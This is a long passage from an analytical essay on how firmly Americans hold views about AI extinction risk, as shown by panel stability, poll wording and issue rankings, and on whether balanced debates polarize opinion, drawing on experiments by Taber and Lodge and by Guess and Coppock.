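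The survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues is a reason for caution in predicting attitudes to AI from attitudes to older technologies. Individualists were more supportive of AI, as they usually are of new technology, but so were egalitarians, who are usually warier of it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have expected automated decisions to weaken unfair hierarchies. More conservative people were less supportive of both AI in general and government regulation of it, but they favored its use in predictive policing and autonomous weapons. The survey took place 18 months before ChatGPT's release and did not ask about extinction, but it shows that people's general attitude to AI can be the opposite of their attitude to particular uses.

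*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 5,255 Americans from a Pew Research Center panel into four classes by how they saw AI's risks. The classes that were more concerned about AI also tended to see driving hazards as more serious, which the study interprets as a sign of underlying worldviews. A simpler explanation would be that some people worry more about everything.

The most direct test of which traits go with concern comes from the website Clearer Thinking. In October 2025, as Travis M. reports in *Study Report*, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others, so the researchers averaged the 16 ratings to measure overall concern. They then tried to predict it from 12 traits, including age, education, income, knowledge of AI, religiosity,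 and how conservative people were in general, on economic questions and on social ones.

Political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. Only being a woman and being spiritual predicted noticeably more concern, and all 12 traits together explained just 8% of the variation. But conservatives were somewhat less worried about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). The values view would predict this, because left and right already disagreed on those subjects. Concern about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans and might harm them, correlated only with spirituality (0.20), not with religiosity. The study offers no good explanation for the difference between spirituality and religiosity.

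Half of the participants also read longer descriptions of each problem. The one on superintelligence warned that it could mean "the end of all life on earth". These participants' average concern was only 0.14 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The longer text could still have divided people, since Kahan and colleagues found a division even though the average hadn't changed. To detect one, the study would have had to compare how conservatives and progressives responded to it.

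These results count against a strong version of the values view, in which Americans had already divided over AI by late 2025, but they can't rule out a smaller divide. The study didn't use Kahan's scales or ask about trust in business, and for particular concerns it listed only correlations above 0.15. If the correlation between conservatism and worry about superintelligence were just below that, about 55% of people in the more worried half of the political spectrum would have above-average concern, compared with 45% in the other half. A ten-point gap could therefore have gone unreported, so the clear division between liberals and conservatives that polls showed by September 2026 may have begun before the study took place.

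## How firmly people hold their views on AI extinction risk

The message view and the party-cue view both assume that most people hold weak opinions on AI extinction. Few researchers would have disputed this in early 2023, because hardly anyone had heard the argument. By September 2026 the subject was in the mainstream news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) covered the reaction to a post by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

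On some measures, Americans have formed opinions about AI since 2023. Their general views on AI are about as steady as views on ordinary policy questions, and most adults have now used it. But few people treat extinction from AI as an important issue, and importance was the best predictor of a stable attitude in Conner and colleagues' study of COVID-19 precautions.

### Stability over four months

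The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of American adults who answered questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Of the original group, 93% came back, so 1,241 people answered both times. The center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, calculated a test-retest correlation for four questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that a person's first answer would not help predict their second.

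| Question | Correlation over four months |
|---|---|
| How often have you used AI in the past month? | 0.66 |
| Will AI's impact on the US over the next ten years be positive or negative? | 0.64 |
| How much have you heard about AI? | 0.56 |
| Would you support or oppose new data centers in your area? | 0.55 |

Suppose we split the panel in half by how pessimistic people are about AI's impact. If opinions follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.64 means that 72% of people would fall in the same half both times, compared with 50% by chance. The figure would be 69% for data centers, and it was 65% on Converse's typical policy question.

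Converse's model assumes that people either have a firm opinion or guess. Under that model, a 72% match would mean that about 44% of Americans have a firm opinion on AI's impact, compared with 30% on his typical question. The time between interviews doesn't matter in that model, but it matters a lot if people change their minds gradually, and the Annenberg panel had only a sixth as long to do so. Opinions on AI therefore look about as steady as ordinary policy opinions and much less steady than party loyalty.

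The correlation for AI use is a useful comparison because that question is about people's own recent behavior. Their opinions about the next ten years were almost as consistent as their reports of AI use in the past month. Some people's habits had changed, though, with the share who said they hadn't used AI in the past month rising from 16% to 21%.

The 0.64 slightly overstates how firmly panelists hold their views, however, because it covers only 1,089 of the 1,241. Most of the other 152 had probably answered "not sure" in at least one of the surveys, and they are the most likely to have no opinion.

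### Real change or measurement error

A correlation of 0.64 can arise because people changed their minds between the two surveys. It can also arise because people kept the same opinion and reported it inconsistently, perhaps because the question was vague or because "somewhat negative" and "very negative" seemed equally good answers. Survey researchers call that inconsistency measurement error. If each answer is a person's real attitude plus a random error, and the question works equally well both times, then

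observed correlation = reliability × true stability

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people, so it would be 1 if everyone reported their attitude perfectly. True stability is the correlation between people's real attitudes on the two occasions. If the question about AI's impact has a reliability of 0.8, dividing the 0.64 correlation between answers by 0.8 gives a true stability of 0.8, which means real attitudes shifted moderately in four months. If its reliability is only 0.64, true stability is 1 and real attitudes did not change.

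Two surveys can't show which of these is right, but a third could. Measurement error lowers every correlation by the same proportion, however far apart the surveys are, while real change builds up over time. Suppose Annenberg questioned the panel again after another four months and the correlation between the second and third surveys was also 0.64. The correlation between the first and the third would then separate the possibilities:

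| What explains the 0.64 | Reliability | True stability over four months | Correlation between first and third surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error only | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Some of each | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Real change only | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

A researcher would work backward from the three correlations:

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second surveys, and so on. With an r₁₃ of 0.51, reliability is 0.64 × 0.64 / 0.51, or 0.80. The three cases would differ more over time. After two years, the correlation with the first survey would still be 0.64 if all the instability were measurement error, about 0.21 in the mixed case and 0.07 if it were all real change. Converse's interviews, which had equal correlations over two and four years, fit the top row of the table.

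This method counts short-lived changes of opinion as measurement error. For example, if a woman reads an alarming headline the day before the second survey, gives a worried answer, and is back to her usual view by the third, her alarm was real but would be counted as error. This is a problem for the debate about AI, because a low reliability could mean either that the question is vague, as Achen argued about Converse's questions, or that people follow the latest message. Pollsters could tell these apart by asking about the same thing in several different ways in each interview. Errors from vague wording should vary from question to question, whereas a frightening headline should push all of a person's answers that day in the same direction.

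Opposition to building data centers locally rose from 49% to 61% between the two Annenberg surveys. Random errors mostly cancel out across a thousand people, so even without a third survey, we can tell that a change this large must be mainly real. The rise doesn't by itself explain the low correlation of 0.55, because if everyone had moved one step toward opposition, they would have kept their positions relative to each other. People must have moved by different amounts, partly because those already strongly opposed could go no further on the scale. The correlation looks more like a sign of opinions still forming than of non-attitudes. The share of people who expected AI's overall impact to be negative went from 41.9% to 39.5%, which could be chance, so that average doesn't show how many individuals changed their minds.

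None of the four questions mentions extinction. The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares covered it, but a debate took place between the two rounds, so the survey tested persuasion rather than stability. Answers about extinction are probably less stable than answers about AI's impact on the country, because people have less experience to base them on, but only a panel survey with a direct question about extinction could confirm this.

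### How much the wording matters

Two polls from April 2023 gave very different impressions of American opinion on AI extinction risk. In YouGov (2023), 19% of people were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 adults and estimated that 9% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. When people had to choose the most likely cause of extinction from a list, about 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

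Someone with a completely settled opinion could give answers that vary this much, so the variation doesn't show that people had no opinion and just reacted to the question. For example, a man might think there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century, with nearly all of the danger after 2070. He might tell YouGov that he is somewhat concerned, because 5% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. He might also tell Rethink Priorities that extinction within ten years is not at all likely, and that nuclear war is the most likely cause of extinction.

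Rethink Priorities similarly noted that "concerned" could refer to how probable people think extinction is, how bad they think it would be, or how anxious they feel. Even questions about likelihood differ. A second YouGov poll that April found that 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but the question set no time limit, so people may have been thinking of the very distant future.

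A better test of whether opinions are weak is to keep the question the same and change what comes before it. YouGov did this after critics complained about its first poll, which had asked about AI overtaking human intelligence, and about a pause in AI development because of "profound risks to society and humanity", before it asked about extinction. The second poll dropped the intelligence question, moved the pause question later, asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, as 10% did. The result was 46% in both polls.

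YouGov also tried three versions of its question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it mentioned technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it added the critics' reply. Each version went to only about 330 people, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several points. But if people simply followed whichever argument they were shown, support should have risen sharply when the question mentioned the fears and fallen back when it added the reply.

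Other answers in the same poll look much less considered. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the human race coming to an end, without mentioning a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it later asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66% were. So at least 23% of respondents were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons but hadn't said they were concerned about extinction. In Zaller's model, this is easy to explain, because "nuclear weapons" brings considerations to mind and "the end of the human race" doesn't. However, people have worried about nuclear war for decades. If their answers about it depend so much on the question, the same inconsistency in answers about AI isn't good evidence that the issue is too new for real opinions.

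Wording made at least as much difference in September 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That month, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. Quinnipiac's national figure was thus 12 points higher than YouGov's figure for liberals, the more worried group. Saying that AI threatens human survival is a weaker claim than saying it will end humanity, and "could potentially" weakens it further.

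A third poll that month, which Public First ran for Politico, asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the answers as 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". The share of Americans who see a risk of extinction is therefore 63% if "moderate" answers count and 37% if they don't. About three months earlier, Jain had found only 27% of voters calling extinction likely. Some of that difference may be real change, because warnings about rogue AI agents were widely reported in between.

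All three September polls also came soon after the argument over Hubinger's post. If alarm about AI fades as quickly as the effects of campaign advertising, much of the concern they recorded could have disappeared by November.

### Knowledge and "don't know" answers

People who have no real opinion on a question sometimes say so. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's sample gave no answer to the question about human survival. By comparison, 13% had no opinion on whether AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, and 12% had none on whether they worried more about people using AI to do harm or about AI agents acting on their own.

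The form of the question probably explains this, since people are unlikely to be surer about the end of humanity than about their own lives. Almost anyone can place themselves somewhere between "very concerned" and "not concerned at all", but choosing between good and harm takes a judgment. Quinnipiac's interviewers also speak to respondents directly, which can discourage them from admitting that they have no opinion, as in Howe and Krosnick's sealed-box example. In a 2026 online YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race and 45% were not, which leaves about 14% without a view.

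Americans admit to having no opinion when a subject is far from their experience. In the Annenberg surveys, 7% were unsure how AI would affect jobs, 17% how it would affect the economy, 26% how it would affect household utility bills and 30% how it would affect competition with China. A third were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI. Extinction is at least as hard to judge as competition with China, yet very few people in the Quinnipiac poll had no answer, so many respondents probably made one up.

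People know more about AI than they did in 2023. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% use AI every day. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, 43% had heard a lot or a great deal about AI, and another 34% a moderate amount. These figures were about the same in the spring, so most people may already have been about as familiar with AI as they would become without some new event.

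People are less sure that they understand AI. In an August 2025 survey reported in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 14% thought they understood the issues surrounding AI a great deal and 41% a fair amount. The same survey let people choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 16% chose robots or AI, fewer than chose an asteroid.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of extinction risks, uses a tougher test of whether people connect AI with extinction. In each survey, it asks 300 Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, without giving them a list. The share who mentioned AI or something similar, such as robots, rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, after the summer of 2026.

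An open question measures accessibility, one of the properties of a strong attitude, because people can only mention what comes to mind. But the observatory warns that some participants didn't take its questions seriously, and it doesn't regard the 34% as very meaningful by itself. Its participants also come from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and they were probably unusual. It's usually easier to pick an answer from a list than to think of it, yet 24% of them mentioned AI unprompted a few months after only 16% of YouGov's more representative sample had picked it from a list. The rise over time is better evidence than the level, since the observatory used the same method throughout.

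People can also use a chatbot every day without hearing why some researchers think a more capable system could kill everyone. It's unclear how using AI affects people's views of it. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 63% of those who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never did. In the Annenberg survey three years later, 29% of heavy users expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 9% of non-users. Age could account for some of the 2023 pattern, because adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned. But frequent users may also expect more from AI in general and still take the worst case more seriously.

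### Importance

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of Americans worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, while fewer than 10% worried a lot. These figures are three years old, so they don't show whether people care about AI now.

EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites an AP-NORC survey from 8–12 October 2026 in which 35% of Americans named AI among the most important issues for their vote. Respondents could name several issues, and 85% named the economy, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. AI's share seems respectable for a subject that hardly featured in politics a few years earlier.

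However, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters on 10–12 October to name, in their own words, the single most important problem facing the country. The pollsters sorted the answers into categories and had none for AI, though they had categories for education and the media, each with 0%. The "other" category held 2%, so at most about one voter in fifty named AI, unless the pollsters counted some of those answers under the economy or another subject. On election day, three weeks later, about four in ten voters chose the economy as the top issue and three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

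Few voters who think AI extinction likely consider AI a top issue. In Jain's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, and only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. About two-thirds of the 6% who put AI in their top two must therefore have done so for some other reason, such as jobs.

Jain thinks people see the danger as theoretical unless it affects their own lives. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found something similar about generative AI. About 40% of Americans saw it as very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% saw it as that risky for themselves. Extinction would affect them too, but it is hard to feel personally at risk from something that has never happened to anyone.

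Data centers are an example of what happens when AI becomes a local issue. Between the two Annenberg surveys, the share of Americans strongly opposed to new ones in their area rose from 31% to 44%. EconoTimes reports that in October, 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-center construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress. Many of them may never have thought about the issue two years earlier, so its novelty did not stop them from caring about it. Jain draws a comparison with abortion. Polls showed that overturning Roe v. Wade was unpopular, but they gave little warning of how much it would hurt Republicans until the court did it.

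Issue rankings may understate how firmly people hold their views on extinction risk, for two reasons. First, Rethink Priorities suggests that people may worry more about everyday harms, such as losing a job, because they feel able to do something about them. Someone could be convinced that AI will kill everyone but vote on grocery prices because they think no member of Congress can stop AI from doing so. Second, people who have thought carefully about the risk and firmly rejected it have no reason to rank AI highly, so a ranking would count them as indifferent. Quinnipiac found that 11% of Americans weren't concerned at all about AI threatening human survival, but it's impossible to tell how many of them had a considered view.

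### Certainty

Many people give pollsters emphatic answers about AI extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll 38% were very concerned, and in the Public First poll 17% thought it almost certain that AI would eventually destroy humanity. If a sixth of American adults had really been convinced of this in September, some would surely have named it in October as the most important problem facing the country, but almost nobody did. Some may have felt helpless or taken "eventually" to mean centuries from now, which could explain part of the discrepancy. But many who chose "almost certain" were probably expressing alarm about AI or dislike of it, rather than a forecast they would defend.

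Some people may also hide their views. Rethink Priorities tested for this by asking people what percentage of other Americans thought human extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. Someone who hides their own worry for fear of looking foolish may still reveal it when guessing about others. The median guess was 13%, slightly more than the 9% who gave that answer about themselves. Some people may have played down their own fears, or people may just have overestimated everyone else's, but Rethink Priorities couldn't tell which.

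The best direct evidence of how certain people are is still that newcomers in the Harvard audience became more confident, but they are a poor guide to everyone else.

### Whether the premise still holds

Most Americans' views on AI extinction risk are probably still weakly held, though their views on AI in general are not. Opinions about AI's effect on the country are about as stable as opinions on policy issues, and opinions about data centers are becoming intense. People now have some view on extinction, but most give the subject little weight, and the size of the worried majority depends on the question asked.

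More knowledge should still make people somewhat harder to sway, even if they don't care much about the issue. Suppose a typical American had one consideration on each side in 2023 and now has four on each side, from news reports, using chatbots and arguing with friends. On Zaller's formula, one new warning would have raised the chance of a worried answer from 50% to 67% in 2023, but would raise it only to 56% now. The same person would still give inconsistent answers from one interview to the next, because their considerations are as evenly balanced as before. Party cues would also have less effect. After Blue and Green supporters each accepted one cue from their own leaders, the gap between them would be about 11 points if they had started with four considerations on each side, compared with about 33 points if they had started with one.

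## Whether hearing both sides pushes people apart

A debate on AI extinction gives people arguments both for and against worry. If most people's opinions are weak, the arguments should roughly offset each other and leave people close to where they started. The main reason to fear that a debate would push people apart is an experiment on the death penalty. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) argued that people with strong opinions accept evidence they like at face value, look for flaws in the rest, and so end up further apart after reading the same mixed evidence.

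### The death penalty experiment

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. For each study, the student first saw only the result and said how much it had changed their mind, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the study's methods and critics' objections, rated the study, explained the ratings in an essay, and said again how much their mind had changed.

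Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the results in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that favored deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the other study, and opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further toward the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

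When the students had seen only a card with a study's result, both groups said they had moved toward the death penalty after the favorable study and away from it after the unfavorable one. They reported moving apart only after reading the details and criticisms, which may have given them reasons to dismiss the study they disliked. A debate also supplies such reasons, because each speaker attacks the other's evidence.

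Even at face value, the experiment can't show what happens to people with weak opinions, because Lord and colleagues left them out. It also relied on students' own reports of how they had changed. A supporter who has just read a study he thinks is bad may say it strengthened his view when he only means that he still holds it. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, also found polarization on capital punishment when they used reported change. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared opinions measured before and after the reading has found it.

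Some individuals may still polarize when the average doesn't. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that this is "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence. They distinguished moving from a moderate position to an extreme one from moving from neutral to moderate, which they called "articulating a position". The second change could be common on a subject as new as AI extinction. If 100 people with no view watched a debate, and 30 came out slightly worried and 30 slightly dismissive, only 40 would still be neutral, but nobody would have become extreme.

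### Strong views and political knowledge

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, agreed that self-reported change was weak evidence, but believed that polarization was real. They suspected that earlier researchers had missed it because their arguments were too dull to provoke a reaction. Many had also measured opinion with a single question, on which people who start at the end of the scale can't give a more extreme answer later. Taber and Lodge used six questions, and took their arguments from the publications of interest groups and parties.

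They ran two nearly identical studies, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. In one task, students chose eight of 16 arguments about gun control or affirmative action to read, seeing only each argument's source, such as the National Rifle Association, before they chose. In the other, students were told to set their feelings aside and rate the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against. Students answered the six questions before and after each task.

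Taber and Lodge then calculated how many points apart students finished for each point apart they had started. A figure of 1 means the distances stayed the same, and 1.30 means two students who started 10 points apart would, on average, finish 13 points apart. Each figure below comes from about a third of the students, or roughly 40 people.

| Task | Weakest views | Strongest views | Least political knowledge | Most political knowledge |
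|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated arguments on affirmative action | 1.02 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| Rated arguments on gun control | 0.91 | 1.21 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| Chose arguments on affirmative action | 1.10 | 1.18 | 0.93 | 1.33 |
| Chose arguments on gun control | 1.14 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 1.22 |

None of the figures for students with weak views differs reliably from 1. Taber and Lodge's explanation is that biased reasoning takes effort, so a person needs a motive to defend an opinion and enough knowledge to do it. Students with strong views or a lot of knowledge spent 25% to 50% longer reading arguments they disagreed with. In the second study, the most knowledgeable students also wrote down the most objections to those arguments. When they could choose, they picked like-minded sources 70% to 75% of the time. Students with weak views and little knowledge spent longer on the arguments they agreed with.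 Taber and Lodge think these students lack the motive and the means to argue back, not that they are fairer.

If that is right, a debate on AI extinction should do little to divide the general public for now. The people at risk of polarizing would be those who already feel strongly about AI and know a lot about it. But the evidence is thinner than the pattern in the table suggests. When students chose their own arguments on gun control, those with strong views barely differed from those with weak views.

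Coppock's more basic objection is that Taber and Lodge didn't randomly assign what students read. Students who picked six arguments from their own side and two from the other may have moved further toward their own side because they read more arguments for it. That would explain polarization in the choosing task but not in the rating task, where everyone saw the same eight arguments. Coppock's other objection, that the study had no comparison group, does apply to the rating task. Without one, nobody can tell whether the students moved apart because of the arguments or because they answered the same questions twice.

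### Tests with a comparison group

Guess and Coppock ran three experiments that met both objections. They first asked people their opinions, to separate supporters from opponents, and then randomly assigned what each person saw.

The first experiment took place in June 2016, soon after a mass shooting in Orlando, with 2,122 participants from a nationally representative panel. Participants saw an invented study linking strict gun laws to fewer deaths and injuries, one linking them to more, or neither. The unfavorable study reduced support for stricter laws by about 7 percentage points among people who had supported them and by about 3 points among opponents, though the smaller drop could be chance. In the second experiment, 1,169 people recruited online each watched two videos, most of which argued for or against a higher minimum wage. In the third, 686 people received pairs of studies based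 on the 1979 materials.

Guess and Coppock estimated 24 effects across the three experiments, for people with different starting views. In 23 cases opinion moved in the direction of the information, and 11 of the 24 estimates were statistically significant. They admit that these results can't rule out backlash in some individuals, since the average can move with the information even if a few people move against it.

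The gun experiment also measured how important the issue was to people. The unfavorable study reduced support for stricter laws by 12 points among those who considered gun control unimportant, 16 among those in the middle, and 1 among those who considered it important. So people who cared about the issue mostly kept their views, and the study didn't push them toward stricter laws.

Most of these comparisons involve people who heard one side. But in two of the experiments, some people got one item on each side while others got material with no clear message, either two dull videos about state wage rules or two studies with inconclusive results. The difference between those groups is the effect of hearing both sides:

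| Question | Effect on opponents | Effect on supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred minimum wage | +$0.60 | +$0.49 |
| Support for raising the minimum wage (1 to 7) | −0.34 | −0.07 |
| Support for the death penalty (1 to 7) | +0.06 | +0.19 |
| Belief that the death penalty reduces crime (1 to 7) | +0.30 | +0.28 |

Polarization would appear as a minus sign for opponents and a plus sign for supporters. In every row, both groups moved in the same direction, and any difference in how far they moved was well within the range of chance.

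The 118 people in the last two rows also answered the 1979 questions about how much their minds had changed. By that measure, they polarized even more than the Stanford students had. Supporters of the death penalty said they had moved 2.6 points in its favor, and opponents said they had moved 3.1 points against it. So the same people, reading the same two studies, seem to polarize when researchers ask them how they have changed, but not when researchers compare their opinions with those of a control group.

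In one less reassuring result from the minimum wage experiment, answers spread out more after one of the four pairings of opposing videos, as they would if hearing both sides pushed people apart. That pairing set Robert Reich, a left-leaning former Secretary of Labor, against an economics professor. Guess and Coppock point out that answers also spread out when everyone moves the right way but some people move much further than others. Reich's politics may have acted as a cue, but this was only one pairing. When both presenters were young, the answers were no more spread out than after the dull videos.

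### Why polarization is hard to detect

To find out whether a debate polarizes people, researchers have to measure its effect on each group and subtract one from the other. That difference is much harder to estimate than the average effect. Suppose N people take part, half of them watch a debate, and answers have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is then

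average effect: 2σ / √N

difference in effect between two equal groups: 4σ / √N

The second is twice as large because each group contains only half the participants, and subtracting one uncertain number from another combines their uncertainties. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

An effect usually has to be about 2.8 standard errors in size for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Coppock expects a typical persuasive message to move opinion by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which leads to these sample sizes:

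| What researchers want to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 0.1 standard deviations | 3,100 |
| A difference between groups of 0.1 | 12,500 |
| A difference between groups of 0.05 | 50,000 |

In the flat tax experiment's online sample, Senator Paul's article moved Republicans 0.59 points further than Democrats, with a standard error of 0.25, so the difference is probably real. Among the policy professionals, the difference was 0.23 with a standard error of 0.32, so Democrats could have moved somewhat more than Republicans, or Republicans much more than Democrats.

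The same caution applies to the tests of hearing both sides. On support for the death penalty, the gap between the two groups grew by 0.13 points with a standard error of about 0.19, so the test could have missed a true increase of half a point on the seven-point scale. Guess and Coppock's experiments are good evidence against dramatic polarization but weak evidence against mild polarization.

Coppock's book draws on 23 survey experiments, and information did not move groups in opposite directions in any of them. He concedes that the strictest version of his claim, that messages affect everyone equally, is "trivially easy" to disprove with a big enough sample. His main claim is that the differences in effect are rarely large enough to matter in politics.

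Differences can last, however. Ten days after reading the flat tax article, Republicans in the online sample had kept 80% of the effect and Democrats 58%. Republicans were still about 0.9 points higher than they would have been without the article, and Democrats about 0.3, so the article had widened the gap between them by about 0.6 points, the same as at first.

### How two arguments cancel, and how they fail to

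Coppock offers a Bayesian explanation of how people can rate an argument as poor and still move toward it. In Bayesian reasoning, a person compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false, and adjusts their belief by the ratio. His example is a climate skeptic who thinks scientists would announce warming whether or not it was happening. Even she might think the announcement slightly more likely if warming were real, so her belief in it rises from 1% to 1.01%.

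Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and a man thinks the chance is 60%. Both read a warning that they consider 1.5 times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. Her estimate rises to 14% and his to 69%. They then read a reassuring article that they consider 1.5 times as likely to appear if the danger is not real. Their estimates return to 10% and 60%, so they disagree exactly as much as before.

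Now suppose each of them treats the article they dislike as worthless. She ignores the warning and falls to 7%, while he ignores the reassurance and rises to 69%. The gap between them widens from 50 points to 62, though neither reacted against anything they read. The absence of backlash in experiments with one-sided messages therefore doesn't show what a debate will do. That depends on whether people discount the other side's arguments more than their own side's, and by how much.

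In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Coppock's book, the political scientist Andrew Little argues that people's wish to protect their opinions usually weakens the effect of an unwelcome argument and rarely reverses it. Diana Mutz adds that if everyone's opinions shift in the same direction by similar amounts, hearing more arguments won't bring people to agreement either.

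Opposing arguments also cancel only when they are about equally good. Chong and Druckman tested this with adults and college students, using arguments about limits on urban growth and about whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often people heard it, and competition between arguments reduced their influence but did not eliminate it. A strong warning about AI could therefore outweigh several weak reassurances. If Blue and Green supporters agreed that the warning was stronger, both would become more worried, and the debate would shift opinion without dividing it. When days or weeks separate two opposing messages, the later one tends to have more influence.

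### Experiments with messages about AI

Few experiments have given people both sides on AI, and the available results show little sign of division. In Battiston and colleagues' survey on automation, political ideology made no significant difference to how people responded, and the effects on policy preferences didn't last. But even with 11,418 people, the survey could have missed a difference between left and right. If the sample was split evenly among three messages and a control group, comparing how left and right responded to one message would involve about 5,700 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. That is larger than the whole effect Coppock expects from a typical message.

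In the nanotechnology experiment, by contrast, balanced information did move people with different values apart, without any party cue.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a short text on the environmental benefits of AI, a short text on its environmental costs, or no text. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised people's expectations of AI's effect on the environment by about 21 points and the negative text lowered them by about 29. The negative text also lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by about 11 points, while the positive text barely changed them. That could mean that bad news about AI affects people's other opinions of it more than good news does. Brodeur and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their positive text was mostly about energy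 use in buildings. If bad news has more influence, a balanced debate should leave people of all parties somewhat more negative about AI.

Whether a text was attributed to a scientist or a journalist made little difference. People can apparently take in information about AI without caring much who supplies it, as long as the source has no obvious political side.

The closest thing to a test on extinction risk is Kestin and Soares' survey at the Harvard event, where the audience heard both sides. Newcomers changed their views more than well-informed people did, which fits Taber and Lodge's account of weak and strong views. But the audience chose to attend, so a mixed public might respond differently.

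### When a debate should start to polarize

Debates should polarize more people as more of them acquire strong views. At first the effect on the public would be slight. Suppose 10% of the worried and 10% of the unworried hold strong views, and these two groups are 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. If a debate widened that gap by 30%, the increase Taber and Lodge found among the students with the strongest views who rated arguments on affirmative action, it would grow to 78 points. The average gap between all the worried and all the unworried would grow by less than two points, which few polls could detect. The people with strong views might still write most of the articles and posts that everyone else reads.

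These minorities may also be harder to study than students with opinions on gun control. Velez and Liu note in *Confronting Core Issues* that researchers have rarely found polarization in experiments on hot-button issues, but know little about how people respond when an argument attacks one of their most deeply held positions. People who have changed careers to work on AI safety, or spent years arguing that the danger is hype, probably hold such a position on AI extinction.

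Party labels could polarize a much larger group, because they also affect weakly held opinions. Coppock's theory leaves out messages about which group supports what, but two of his critics, Eunji Kim and John Sides, think most political messages now carry such cues. Sides also notes that the parties have drifted apart on many issues outside the laboratory. Coppock names abortion as an exception to parallel movement.

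Suppose a debate on AI extinction contains two good warnings and two good reassurances. If no speaker has a party label, Blue and Green supporters accept all four. If a Blue senator gives the warnings and a Green senator the reassurances, people accept everything from their own side and reject some or all of the rest. Using Zaller's formula, the gap in the chance of a worried answer would be:

| What people do | Starting with one consideration on each side | Starting with four on each side |
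|---|---|---|
| Accept every argument | none | none |
| Reject half of the other side's arguments | 20 points | 9 points |
| Reject all of the other side's arguments | 50 points | 20 points |

So people with weak opinions are divided least by a debate when its arguments aren't tied to a political side, but they would be divided most if the arguments were.

An argument can also signal a side without naming a party. A speaker who calls AI risk a scare story by billionaires who want their competitors regulated, or who blames the danger on greedy corporations, tells listeners which kind of person is supposed to agree. On Kahan's theory, listeners would then judge the argument partly by whether they see themselves as that kind of person. A speaker who describes how a system might resist being switched off gives much less indication of who is supposed to agree.

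Researchers could test this by showing people the same debate with and without party labels and comparing how the gap between Blue and Green supporters changes. About 800 participants would usually be enough to detect a 20-point gap opened by the labels, but detecting a 9-point gap would take nearly 4,000.

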